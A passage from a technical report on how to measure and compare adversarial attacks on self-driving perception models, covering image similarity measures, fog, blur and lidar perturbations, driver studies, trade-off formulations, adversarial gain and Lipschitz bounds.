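$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + C_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2}$$

The left-hand fraction compares average brightness, and the right-hand one compares contrast and pattern. C₁ and C₂ are small constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255, which keep the fractions stable in dark or flat areas. The final score is the average over all windows, and it is 1 for identical images.

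Three changes with the same RMS size, 8 grey levels, show what SSIM adds to a pixel norm:

| Change | SSIM of the window |
|---|---|
| Brightening a flat grey area from 120 to 128 | 0.998 |
| Adding a chequerboard of +8 and −8 to the same flat area | 0.48 |
| Adding the chequerboard to a busy texture with a standard deviation of 40 | 0.98 |

This fits everyday experience, since speckle is easier to see on a clear sky than on a hedge.

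LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images by passing them through a neural network trained to recognise objects. The "patch" in its name means a small piece of an image, not an adversarial patch. LPIPS calculates the differences between the two images' activations, the network's internal responses, at several layers, then squares the differences, weights them and adds them up. Its developers fitted the weights to people's judgements of which of two distorted images looked closer to an original. A score of 0 means no measured difference, and higher scores mean larger differences.

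Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, report both scores for a large set of attacked images. They were testing software that detects AI-generated pictures, so the images are not driving scenes, but the L∞ budgets are familiar ones. The table gives the mean scores, with standard deviations after the ± sign:

| L∞ budget | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
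| 16/255 | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.13 |

At the smallest budget, the standard deviation of LPIPS is almost as large as its mean, so the same budget distorts some images far more than others. Eddoubi and colleagues avoid calling any of these perturbations imperceptible because both scores measure a distance between images, and a low distance does not prove that people cannot see the change.

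Like the RMS pixel change, an SSIM averaged over the frame can hide a local change. Even if SSIM fell to 0 throughout the 500-pixel patch on the sign at 15 metres, the frame average would still be about 0.9998. An evaluator who wants to know whether the patch stands out should compute SSIM on a crop around the sign.

Another weakness of LPIPS is that it relies on the same kind of network that adversarial attacks fool. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) noted in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that researchers want a measure of similarity partly to test deep networks, yet some of the best available measures are themselves deep networks. An attacker who knows that the evaluator uses LPIPS could search for a change that people see easily but that barely affects the LPIPS score.

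### Fog, colour and blur

*A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (Machiraju and Balasubramanian, 2020) trained an image generator to make clear road scenes foggy while shifting a steering network's output by at least 0.5 radians (29 degrees of steering-wheel angle). The foggy images differed from the clear ones by an RMS change of about 55 grey levels, nearly seven times the common budget of 8, and their average SSIM was 0.52. That SSIM is close to the RAID score for noise-like perturbations at 32/255, although fog is a more familiar sight than coloured noise.

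SSIM also did not distinguish harmful fog from ordinary fog. When Machiraju and Balasubramanian trained the generator without the steering objective, its images had an SSIM of 0.51. Yet the network's predicted steering angles for the two kinds of fog differed by 1.09 radians (62 degrees) on average.

They propose replacing visual similarity with *task-perceptual similarity*, under which a change is acceptable if a person would still give the same answer to the task. This is a better criterion for weather, but the evaluator has to test it on people. Machiraju and Balasubramanian assumed that a driver would steer the same way in fog, and asked ten participants only whether the images looked real. On average, about 48% found the fog realistic enough beside photographs of actual fog. The criterion also depends on the task, since fog may lower the safe speed without changing the correct steering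 angle.

A natural way to measure fog is by the visibility in metres. In a simple physical model, the contrast of an object falls with distance d as e^(−βd), where β describes the density of the fog. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which is about 3/β. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a sign keeps 64% of its contrast at 15 metres and 26% at 45 metres. Two evaluators with different cameras can reproduce that condition. A generator that learns fog from photographs has no visibility setting, so its user would have to estimate the visibility from the finished images.

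Colour shifts and blur have parameters of their own. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection*, tested ten models that locate objects on a map-like view from above, using several cameras. Their benchmark allowed these changes:

- brightness could rise or fall by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, saturation by 30%, and hue by 54 degrees on the colour wheel;
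- the frame could shift or stretch by up to 10%, to imitate a vehicle with different cameras;
- motion blur used a kernel (the small grid of weights that smears the image) 9 pixels wide, at any angle.

For a grey pixel, the brightness limit alone allows a change of about 76 grey levels. These limits describe the changes much better than a norm would, but they do not determine the damage. On clear images, one version of a detector called PETR correctly matched about 36 objects per frame. A 9-pixel blur at the extreme fixed settings reduced that to 30 or 31. When Wang and colleagues searched for the worst angle and direction for each camera, the number fell to 7, and even trying random settings reduced it to about 10. An evaluator who reports only "blur, 9 pixels" therefore omits the angle and direction, which mattered most. Evaluators also need to report the image width with the kernel width,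 because a 9-pixel blur degrades a small image more.

The parameters have no common scale. The detector ORA3D had a mean average precision (a standard accuracy score for detectors, from 0 to 1) of 0.36 on clear images, 0.28 under the colour shift and 0.13 under the geometric change. The larger drop under the geometric change does not show that geometry is the greater weakness, because nobody has established that a 10% shift of the frame is as likely as a 30% change in saturation, or as large in any other sense.

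### Lidar

A lidar sensor measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points in three dimensions. An attacker may move points, remove them or add new ones. Since the number of points can change, the evaluator cannot simply subtract one cloud from the other. The *Chamfer distance* instead pairs every point with its nearest neighbour in the other cloud:

$$D_C(P, Q) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \min_{q \in Q} \|p - q\|^2 + \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \min_{p \in P} \|q - p\|^2$$

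Here P is the original point cloud, Q is the attacked one, and |P| and |Q| are the numbers of points in each. If the coordinates are in metres, the result is in square metres.

The Chamfer distance gives isolated points a lot of weight because it squares the distances between points. If an attacker moves all of a cloud's 1,000 points by 10 cm, the Chamfer distance is at most 0.02. Adding a single point 10 metres from all the others gives 0.1, five times as much. Sliding points along a densely scanned wall barely changes the Chamfer distance, because each one lands close to another point.

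Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, compared the three kinds of change on SECOND, a detector that finds objects in lidar data. They recorded five minutes of simulated driving and measured how much of its mean average precision the detector kept:

| Attack | Limit | Chamfer distance | Precision kept |
|---|---|---|---|
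| Move existing points | 10 cm per point | 0.0153 | 73% |
| Remove points | 1% of points | 0.0704 | 92% |
| Add points | 300 points, each up to 50 cm from its starting place | 0.0013 | 78% |

Removing points produced by far the largest Chamfer distance and did the least damage. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues conclude that moving existing points harms the detector more than adding new ones. This is true at these limits, but adding points does more harm at similar Chamfer distances. When existing points could move by only 3 cm, the Chamfer distance was 0.0018 and the detector kept 93% of its precision. Adding points gave a distance of 0.0013, and the detector kept 78%.

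Some evaluations of lidar attacks use the Chamfer distance to measure perceptibility, but drivers don't look at lidar scans. The practical constraints are whether an attacker could produce the false points and whether the vehicle's software would reject them as implausible. The largest displacement and the number of points added or removed relate more directly to these constraints, so evaluations should report them alongside the Chamfer distance.

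### Asking drivers

When visibility matters, an evaluator can measure it by testing people. *Avara* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a virtual-reality test for drivers who supervise an automated car and must take over if it fails. The participant wears a headset with an eye tracker and rides at 30 mph, with no other traffic, through three junctions with stop signs. The first sign is normal, the second is dirty and the third carries an adversarial pattern. The car stops by itself at the first two and drives through the third unless the participant intervenes.

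The eight adversarial signs included two FGSM images, a sign with stickers, three versions of a shadow attack, and SLAP, which uses projected light. Ma and colleagues recorded how long participants fixed their gaze on each sign, whether they took control, and how abnormal they later rated the sign from 1 to 5. They report 89 participants in their description of the experiment but mention 60 elsewhere in the paper.

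Participants noticed the attacks. On average, they rated the adversarial signs 3.60 for abnormality and the dirty sign 2.28, and they looked at the adversarial signs for longer. The figures for taking control are harder to interpret, partly because the car had already stopped for the dirty sign, so participants had less reason to intervene there. The share who took control at the adversarial sign also varies within the paper, from 69% in the comparison of sign types to 42% in the results for the first drive. The 42% figure rose to 64% after an explanation of adversarial attacks and a second drive, but some of that increase may come from practice.

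Participants sometimes looked at a sign without acting on it. SLAP was among the attacks they looked at longest, but only 52% took control when they encountered it, compared with 81% for the shadow attack. One participant saw the faintest shadow but thought it was an ordinary one.

Ma and colleagues then compared these reactions with four image measures: L1, L2, structural similarity and perturbation sensitivity distance (PSD), which gives more weight to changes in smooth areas. No measure predicted all the reactions. A larger L1 change went with more people taking control (a correlation of 0.43), but the correlation was −0.18 for L2 and practically zero for PSD. A larger L2 change went with longer looks (0.36) and, oddly, with lower ratings for abnormality (−0.39). With only eight images, one unusual sign can shift a correlation a lot. The results are good evidence against using an image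 measure in place of drivers' reactions, but they only weakly indicate which measure is best.

### Does an attack have to be small?

All of these measures of visibility assume that attackers want to stay unseen. Gilmer and colleagues question this. They describe five rules that an attacker might have to obey, and looked for a real situation that fits each one:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
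|---|---|
| A change that nobody can distinguish from the original | No compelling case found |
| Any change that preserves the content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| Anything that looks or sounds genuine | An advertisement that secretly commands a voice assistant |
| Anything that carries the required content | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A mask that unlocks a stolen phone |

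Gilmer and colleagues counted more than fifty papers on defences that gave the attacker a random image and a small norm budget. The papers usually justified this with the example of an altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues reply that someone who wants to cause a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which needs no knowledge of machine learning and works against every model. An attacker who prefers to alter the sign has no reason to keep the change below a few grey levels, because people driving past have no clean copy to compare it with. The alteration only has to avoid suspicion, as graffiti or a shadow might.

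Subtlety has some value to an attacker, since a faint alteration may stay in place longer and is easier to deny. Gilmer and colleagues accept both advantages, but an attacker who cannot make an invisible change can still make a visible one. This argument is convincing for roadside attacks. It is weaker for an attacker inside the vehicle's network who alters camera frames, because software could compare those frames with data from other sensors. Even there, a pixel norm is only a rough guide to what such a check would catch.

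Small perturbations are still useful for studying a model. If no pixel changes by more than a few grey levels, the pedestrians and lane lines in the image stay the same, so the evaluator can reuse the original labels. A person may have to relabel a heavily altered image. Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, adds in a footnote that work on small perturbations is worthwhile as basic research into how deep networks fail.

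A norm budget also lets researchers compare attacks fairly with random noise. Eddoubi and colleagues kept the attack and the noise within the same L∞ limits. The detectors' ability to rank generated images above real ones fell by 65% to 87% under attack and by 10% to 16% with noise.

Passing such a test does not show that a model can withstand larger changes. Gilmer and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand small perturbations. Nobody had yet broken it within its L∞ limit. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background, leaving the digit readable, the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at random angles also fooled the network, typically within six attempts. Good results at 8/255 are therefore no reason to expect a driving model to withstand a sticker attack.

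### Choosing a measure

The size of an attack should be in the units that limit the attacker, with a separate check on whether people or software would notice it:

| Attack | Size to report | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Faint change to the whole frame | RMS pixel change and L∞ norm | SSIM or LPIPS; viewers, if the claim is that nobody can see it |
| Patch | Width and height in centimetres, share of the object, placement, pixel area at each distance | People who pass the object at driving speed |
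| Fog | Visibility in metres | Whether it looks real and the correct answer stays the same |
| Colour shift or blur | Change in brightness, saturation and hue; length and angle of the blur, with the image width | Whether a camera could produce it on the road |
| Shift or stretch of the frame | Percentage of the image's width and height | Whether a different or badly mounted camera could cause it |
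| Lidar | Largest displacement, points added and removed, Chamfer distance | Whether an attacker could create the points and the software would accept them |

No formula converts these units into one another, so an evaluator cannot say whether a 34 cm patch is larger or smaller than fog with a visibility of 100 metres. The evaluator can instead set each to a strength that the vehicle could plausibly meet and compare their effects on the model's output.

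## Trading pixel change against output deviation

Larger perturbations usually move a model's output further. To compare attacks of different sizes, an evaluator has to decide how much extra deviation justifies a given increase in pixel change. Researchers do this in four main ways, which can rank the same attacks differently.

Take an invented test of a steering model. Three attacks alter the same frame, and the evaluator records the RMS pixel change (the typical change per colour value) and how far the steering angle moves from the clean prediction:

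| Attack | RMS pixel change | Steering deviation | Deviation per grey level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 grey levels | 2° | 4° |
| B | 4 grey levels | 12° | 3° |
| C | 8 grey levels | 14° | 1.75° |

Suppose a deviation of less than 10° does no harm on this road. Then attack A is harmless, while B and C are dangerous.

### Four formulations

Let s(δ) be the attack size and D(δ) the output deviation. The evaluator can set a budget ε and look for the largest deviation within it, as PGD does:

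$$\max_\delta\; D(\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(\delta) \le \epsilon$$

With a budget of 4 grey levels, B wins because C is too large. With a budget of 8, C wins.

The evaluator can also set a required deviation τ and look for the smallest perturbation that achieves it:

$$\min_\delta\; s(\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\delta) \ge \tau$$

If τ is 10°, B ranks first, because A falls short of τ and C is twice as large as B. Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024) set up their attack in this way in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, minimising the difference between the original and attacked images on the condition that the detector's confidence in each object drops below the level at which it reports a box.

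Neither formulation needs a conversion between grey levels and degrees. A weighted sum does, and the conversion factor is the exchange rate λ:

$$\max_\delta\; D(\delta) - \lambda\, s(\delta)$$

In this example, λ is in degrees per grey level. It sets how much deviation each grey level has to buy:

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.9 | 11 | 12 | C |
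| 1 | 1.5 | 8 | 6 | B |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | −10 | A |
| 5 | −0.5 | −8 | −26 | No attack |

Comparing neighbours gives the values of λ at which the best choice changes. C is 4 grey levels larger than B and causes 2° more deviation, or 0.5° per extra level, so it scores highest only if λ is below 0.5. B is 3.5 levels larger than A and causes 10° more deviation, or about 2.86° per extra level, so it scores highest when λ is between 0.5 and 2.86. A scores highest between 2.86 and 4. Above 4, all three scores are negative, so leaving the image unchanged is best, with a score of zero.

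The last formulation maximises the ratio of deviation to size, known as adversarial gain:

$$\max_\delta\; \frac{D(\delta)}{s(\delta)}$$

By this measure A is the best attack, even though it is the only harmless one. The ratio measures how efficiently an attack uses its pixels, but not whether the resulting deviation matters. An attack's weighted score is positive only if its gain exceeds λ, so attacking stops being worthwhile once λ reaches the highest available gain, which is 4 here.

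### How the budget, the required deviation and λ fit together

The trade-off curve plots attack size on the horizontal axis and, on the vertical axis, the largest deviation that any attack of that size or smaller can cause. A budget search fixes the size and finds the deviation on the curve, while a search with a required deviation fixes the deviation and finds the size. Optimizing the weighted sum finds the point where a line of slope λ touches the curve from above. Where the curve is smooth, λ equals its slope, which is the rate at which the largest deviation grows with the budget.

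An attack with the best weighted sum is also a solution to the budget search when the budget is set to that attack's size. Any attack that caused more deviation without being larger would have had a better weighted sum.

The reverse holds only if the curve is concave, that is, if each additional grey level adds no more deviation than the one before. Suppose a fourth attack changes the frame by 3 grey levels and moves the steering by 8°. It is the best attack within a budget of 3, but no value of λ selects it. It beats A only if λ is below 2.4, and B then beats them both. On the graph, the fourth attack lies below the line from A to B, which passes through about 9.1° at 3 grey levels.

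In perception, the curve of output deviation against attack size can easily be non-concave. A detector reports a pedestrian until its confidence drops below a threshold, so its output may hardly change over a range of attack sizes and then change abruptly. When the curve is flat and then jumps, optimizing a weighted sum of pixel change and output deviation can miss the attacks that are too small to cause the jump.

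The usual reference for this problem is *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997). Das and Dennis also observed that evenly spaced weights do not give evenly spaced points on the curve. In the steering example, λ values of 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 all select B, so an evaluator who tried only these would get one point from four searches.

The shape of the curve also depends on how the evaluator expresses size. If the evaluator squares the RMS changes to get mean square errors, the four sizes become 0.25, 9, 16 and 64. The fourth attack then has the best weighted sum for any λ between about 0.57 and 0.69. A budget search gives the same winner under either measure if the evaluator also squares the budget. This is a good reason to prefer budgets and required deviations to weighted sums.

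Some searches combine a budget with an exchange rate. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, looked for universal perturbations against image classifiers. They rejected the plain weighted sum because it can miss parts of a curve and because good weights take a lot of experimenting to find. An earlier version of their method gave no reward at all to perturbations over the limit, which threw away information about how far over they were. They replaced it with a soft penalty that charges only for the excess:

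$$\max_\delta\; D(\delta) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; s(\delta) - \epsilon\big)$$

Their D is the rate of misclassification, and they tighten ε as the search goes on. After 64 rounds, the perturbation had reduced the accuracy of three classifiers from 70–81% to 31–58%.

A soft penalty does not guarantee that the perturbation stays within the budget. With a budget of 4 grey levels in the steering example, B keeps its full score of 12 and C scores 14 − 4λ. If λ is below 0.5, C scores higher than B even though it is twice the permitted size. The evaluator therefore has to check the size of the final perturbation before reporting it as an attack within the budget.

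### What happens to λ when the units change

In the steering example, λ = 1 selects B. If another evaluator repeats the test with pixel values from 0 to 1 and leaves λ at 1, the three attack sizes shrink to about 0.002, 0.016 and 0.031. The penalty becomes very small, so λ = 1 now selects C. The switching points all rise by a factor of 255, from 0.5, 2.86 and 4 to about 128, 729 and 1,020.

Changing the output unit can have the opposite effect. In radians, the three deviations are 0.03, 0.21 and 0.24. If the sizes are still in grey levels, every attack scores worse than no attack at λ = 1. A published λ is therefore of little use without the units of both pixel change and output deviation.

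TU Delft's *Multi-objective optimization using scipy*, a course page, notes that a weighted objective generally needs comparable units and recommends normalising the objectives when tracing a trade-off curve. For attacks, the evaluator can divide the deviation by a tolerated deviation d₀ and the size by a reference budget s₀:

$$\max_\delta\; \frac{D(\delta)}{d_0} - \lambda\, \frac{s(\delta)}{s_0}$$

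With d₀ = 10° and s₀ = 8 grey levels, the example becomes:

| Attack | Share of tolerated deviation | Share of reference budget | Score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| C | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

λ now has no unit. When λ is 1, an attack that uses the whole reference budget is worthwhile only if it causes at least the tolerated deviation. Changing the pixel scale doesn't change the scores, as long as the evaluator also converts the reference budget to the new scale.

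Even after normalising, a poor choice of λ can put the wrong attack first. At λ = 3, A wins again, with a score of about 0.01, although it causes only a fifth of the tolerated deviation. The evaluator can prevent this by first discarding every attack that causes less than the tolerated deviation.

A badly chosen weight can ruin the attack. When Machiraju and Balasubramanian trained their fog generator, they weighted steering deviation by α and a loss that rewards realistic fog by 1 − α. At α = 0.2, the images stayed clear and the steering still changed. At 0.5 the images were wrecked, and at 0.8 they were also poor and the training oscillated. A second type of generator needed an α of 0.07. The realism loss has no physical unit, so another evaluator could not use the α that worked for either generator to decide how much realism to give up for a degree of steering.

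Machiraju and Balasubramanian trained their generator to minimize a loss that included the steering term τ − D, where τ is the required deviation and D is the actual one. As written, τ is a constant, so it does not change the gradient of the loss and cannot affect training. They nevertheless report worse images when they set τ to zero. The difference must have had another cause, such as chance variation between training runs. They could have imposed a real requirement with max(0, τ − D), which stops rewarding further deviation once D reaches τ.

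### Steering and speed together

A driving model often has several outputs, and the evaluator then needs an exchange rate between them as well. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, attacked models that output both steering and acceleration. They limited the perturbation to 2 grey levels for simulated videos and 5 for real ones, and computed one perturbation for all the frames of a video. The attack tried to make the vehicle steer right and speed up. It minimised

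$$a_S L_S + a_A L_A, \qquad L_i = \frac{1}{\beta}\, e^{-\Delta_i/\beta}$$

Here Δ is the deviation in the intended direction, β is a constant, and a_S and a_A are the weights for steering and acceleration. The exponential makes further deviation count for less once an output has moved far.

With equal weights, the search can end up mostly changing whichever output is easier to move. UniAda instead adjusts the weights at each step, based on how strongly each output's weighted loss influences the pixel changes and how far that loss has fallen since the start. An output whose loss has fallen less gets more weight, and the weights always add up to 1.

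On one simulated video, in which the vehicle should stop behind a black car, the acceleration error grew quickly at first while the steering barely moved. UniAda shifted weight to steering, and the weights settled after about 600 steps. The final steering error was 18.6°, compared with 9.6° under equal weights, and the speed error was practically the same. Averaged over seven videos per model, the results were:

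| Model | Equal weights | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|
| CILRS (simulated driving) | 22.2° and 21.9 km/h | 29.2° and 22.3 km/h |
| CILR (simulated driving) | 22.6° and 17.4 km/h | 25.6° and 19.6 km/h |
| MotionTransformer (real driving) | 3.1° and 1.1 km/h | 3.5° and 11.0 km/h |

Adaptive weighting improved the average for both outputs on all three models, so it helps the search. However, it balances the outputs' progress without accounting for danger. It provides no way to determine whether 7° of extra steering error is worse than 10 km/h of extra speed, which depends on the road and on what is ahead.

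Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack for steering alone. On CILRS, it produced an average error of 23.7°, compared with 29.2° for the attack on both outputs. They conclude that the patterns that disturb steering and acceleration complement each other. But the perturbation from the joint attack was within the same budget, so the steering-only search could in principle have found it. Either that search stopped too early, or its exponential loss was a poor substitute for the average error. Either way, an attack on this model's steering can cause a larger average error than 23.7°.

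An evaluator could compare finished attacks by dividing each output's deviation by a tolerated deviation and keeping the largest result. This score exceeds 1 when any output exceeds its tolerance, but it can hide differences in the other outputs. With tolerances of 10° and 10 km/h, the two attacks on the black-car video both score about 2.4 because their speed errors are nearly equal, but only the adaptive attack also exceeds the steering tolerance. The evaluator should therefore report steering and speed separately, even if a combined score guided the search.

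A search can also keep the quantities separate. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) defines three objectives for testing a robot's object detector: the confidence of its correct detections, the overlap between predicted and true boxes, and the magnitude and extent of the perturbation. With separate objectives, a search can keep every attack that no other attack beats on all three, and let users of the results decide how to weigh one objective against another.

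### Adversarial gain

Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, proposed the ratio of output change to input change as a general measure of attacks, mainly with language models in mind. Text has no natural equivalent of a pixel budget, since replacing one word may leave a sentence's meaning intact or reverse it. They borrowed the idea of gain from control theory, where it describes how strongly a system amplifies a disturbance:

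$$\beta_{\mathrm{adv}} = \frac{D_{\mathrm{out}}\big(f(x),\, f(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big)}{D_{\mathrm{in}}\big(x,\, x_{\mathrm{adv}}\big)}$$

The attacker may change the input by any amount. If an attack completely rewrites a sentence, a completely different output is reasonable, and the large input change in the denominator keeps the gain low.

A high gain does not prove that the model made a mistake, so Henderson and colleagues compare it with a baseline from ordinary data. They draw random pairs of unaltered examples and divide the distance between the model's two outputs by the distance between the two inputs. For a model that summarises news, they measured distance with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes to represent the meaning of a text. The average gain was 2.17 on ordinary pairs and 134.62 under attack.

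The ratio is unreliable when the measured input change is close to zero. In one case, the attack replaced a single word in a sentence about a Palestinian prime minister. The embeddings hardly changed, and the distance between the summaries was about 0.47. Henderson and colleagues had added 0.0001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the gain was 4,693.82, which is the distance between the summaries divided by that constant. With a constant of 0.001, the same attack would have scored about 469. In another case, adding two words to a film review left the measured input distance at zero, and the listed gain is infinite.

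Such cases can dominate an average. One score of 4,694 among a thousand zeros gives a mean of 4.7, more than twice the baseline for summaries. For a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the average gain under attack was 13.75, with a confidence interval from −1.93 to 25.32, even though a gain cannot be negative. When Henderson and colleagues divided by the number of changed words instead, the average was 0.121, with an interval from 0.115 to 0.127. An attack must change at least one word, so that denominator is never near zero.

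The same thing can happen with images. A perturbation of 0.001 grey levels that moves the steering by 0.01° has a gain of 10 degrees per level, higher than that of A, B or C. It is harmless, and it would disappear when the software rounds the pixels to whole numbers. Requiring a deviation of at least 10° before computing the gain excludes both this attack and A, and leaves B ranked above C.

Random pairs also make a weak baseline for driving images. Two unrelated frames might differ by 60 grey levels and 6° of steering, a gain of 0.1° per grey level. Attacks A, B and C all have gains many times higher, but they change the pixels much less than the two frames differ. Random noise of the same size as the attack makes a fairer comparison, because the sizes cancel in the ratio of the two gains and leave only the deviations.

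Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, use closer pairs for a related purpose. They train models that predict numbers, such as house prices, and penalise a model when a slight change in its input changes its output too much. The threshold for each training example is the difference between its correct answer and that of its nearest neighbour. They don't penalise smaller changes, since some change is legitimate. A steering model also has to respond when the road starts to bend, so two similar frames from a recorded drive would be a more useful baseline than two random ones.

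### Gradients and Lipschitz bounds

For a very small perturbation, gain is closely related to the gradient. If g is the gradient of the steering angle with respect to the pixel values, the largest gain per unit of L2 norm is ‖g‖₂, the L2 norm of g. Measuring the perturbation by its RMS change multiplies the result by √n, where n is the number of pixel values:

$$\max_\delta \frac{D(\delta)}{\mathrm{RMS}(\delta)} \approx \sqrt{n}\,\|g\|_2$$

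*The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) derives the corresponding expression for linear predictors. Random noise of the same RMS size typically moves the output by ‖g‖₂ per unit, without the factor √n. In a linear model with the steering network's 153,600 inputs, an attack therefore moves the output nearly 400 times as far as noise typically does.

The gradient can be a poor predictor of the effect of larger attacks. If the steering model kept responding at the rate of attack A, a perturbation of 8 grey levels would move the angle by 32°, but attack C moves it by only 14°. The response may have levelled off, or the search used to find C may have missed an attack that moves the angle further. We cannot tell which from the gradient at the clean image.

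A *Lipschitz bound* covers perturbations of every size. A model is K-Lipschitz if, for every input x and every perturbation δ,

$$|f(x+\delta) - f(x)| \le K\, s(\delta)$$

K is therefore an upper limit on the gain. The gain an attack achieves is a lower bound on K, and only a proof about the network can establish an upper bound. If someone proves that the steering model in the example has a K of 5 degrees per grey level, then no attack smaller than 2 grey levels can reach 10°. Since B causes a harmful deviation at 4 grey levels, the smallest harmful perturbation of that frame must lie between 2 and 4 grey levels.

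One K has to hold for all images, so the most sensitive image determines it. Nguyen and Raff point out that this global bound is uninformative about regions where the model is less sensitive. They would prefer a separate constant around each point but knew of no method to enforce one. A very small K is also undesirable, because a model with K = 0 can't be attacked but gives the same answer for every image, so it can't steer.

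Computing the exact K of a deep network is impractical, but its layers give an upper limit. If one layer can at most double a change and the next can at most triple it, together they can multiply it by at most six. In an ordinary network, this product quickly becomes too large to be useful. Twenty layers with a bound of 2 each give a combined bound of more than a million. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) instead build an object detector from layers with a bound of 1. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the bound is the matrix's largest singular value. They keep the other singular values close to 1 too, so that gradients do not fade during training.

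The bound covers only the detector's class scores. It limits how far they can move for a given L2 perturbation, apart from a factor of 3 added by one pooling layer (a layer that condenses its input). Lébé and colleagues left the part that calculates box positions unconstrained because nobody knows how well Lipschitz networks can handle continuous outputs. They also kept the usual final steps of discarding low-confidence boxes and merging overlapping ones, so a small change in a score can push a box below the confidence threshold and remove it. LipSSD therefore does not guarantee that a pedestrian will stay detected or that the box will stay in place, and Lébé and colleagues do not claim a certificate for the detections.

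In tests on KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, the constrained detector, LipSSD, was much harder to attack than an ordinary detector of the same design. An attack on the box positions with an L2 budget of 3 reduced the ordinary detector's mean average precision from 79.8% to 7.0%, and LipSSD's from 76.8% to 48.9%, counting a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least 50%. The robustness of the boxes is an experimental result, and no bound guarantees it. The constraint also lowered precision without any attack, by 3 points on KITTI and by much more on Pascal VOC, a more varied set of photographs, where it fell from 78.7% to 56.6%.

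### Reporting the whole curve

All four formulations reduce a test to one winning attack or one number. Publishing the trade-off curve instead avoids much of the argument about weights. In the example with A, B and C, the largest deviation is 2° for budgets from 0.5 up to 4 grey levels, 12° from 4 up to 8, and 14° at 8. The curve shows that the danger starts at 4 grey levels for a reader who tolerates 10° and at 8 for one who tolerates 13°.

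For a whole dataset, *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends the *robustness–perturbation curve*, which plots the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly as the budget grows. An attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation of each image supplies the whole curve at once. The same method works for steering if the evaluator replaces "correct" with "within the tolerated deviation". Suppose an attack needs 1, 3, 3, 6 and 12 grey levels to push five frames past 10°. The curve then contains these points:

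| Budget in grey levels | Frames still within 10° |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 8 | 20% |
| 16 | 0% |

This is an estimate, because the attack may have missed smaller perturbations that would also work.

The KITTI results show what a single budget can hide. Lébé and colleagues also tested SLipSSD, a version with looser bounds and better precision on clean images. Under an attack that tries to make objects vanish, the three detectors had these precisions:

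| L2 budget | RMS change if the attack uses the whole budget | Ordinary detector | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 79.8% | 80.0% | 76.8% |
| 1 | 0.14 grey levels | 32.7% | 76.3% | 75.9% |
| 3 | 0.43 grey levels | 1.6% | 43.2% | 64.9% |

SLipSSD is slightly ahead at a budget of 1, but LipSSD leads by more than 20 percentage points at a budget of 3. An evaluator who tested only the smaller budget would therefore recommend the detector that fails sooner. The RMS column, calculated for images of 1024×1024 pixels, shows that even the larger budget is small. If the attack spread its changes evenly, rounding to whole grey levels would remove them.

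A curve also needs a size measure that readers can interpret. Pham and colleagues plotted the success rate against image distortion for YOLOv8, a family of detectors in five sizes. Their attack adds noise inside the detected boxes step by step, and stops when it reaches either a target distortion or a target success rate. At 10% distortion it succeeded more than 80% of the time, and further distortion added little. They define distortion as 1 − NCC, where NCC is the normalised cross-correlation between the original image I and the attacked image I′:

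$$\mathrm{NCC} = \frac{\sum_i (I_i - \bar I)(I'_i - \bar I')}{\sqrt{\sum_i (I_i - \bar I)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (I'_i - \bar I')^2}}$$

The bars denote averages over the image. This measure ignores uniform brightening, since adding 50 grey levels to every pixel leaves the correlation at 1 unless some pixels reach their maximum value. For a perturbation unrelated to the image content, a distortion of 10% corresponds to an RMS change of about 48% of the image's standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 50 grey levels, the change is 24 levels, three times the common limit of 8. On one photograph of a bear, the distortion needed to fool the detectors rose from 0.04% for the smallest model to 5.6% for the largest. With the same standard deviation, these distortions correspond to RMS changes of about 1.4 and 18 grey levels. Fooling the largest model therefore took a pixel change about 12 times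 as large, although the distortion percentage was 140 times as high.

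## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

The curves in the previous section depend on what "within the tolerated deviation" means. An evaluator has to decide what to measure the deviation from, how much to tolerate, and whether to count frames, objects or whole drives. Depending on these choices, the same attacked outputs can produce a success rate near 0% or near 100%.

### The clean prediction or the correct answer

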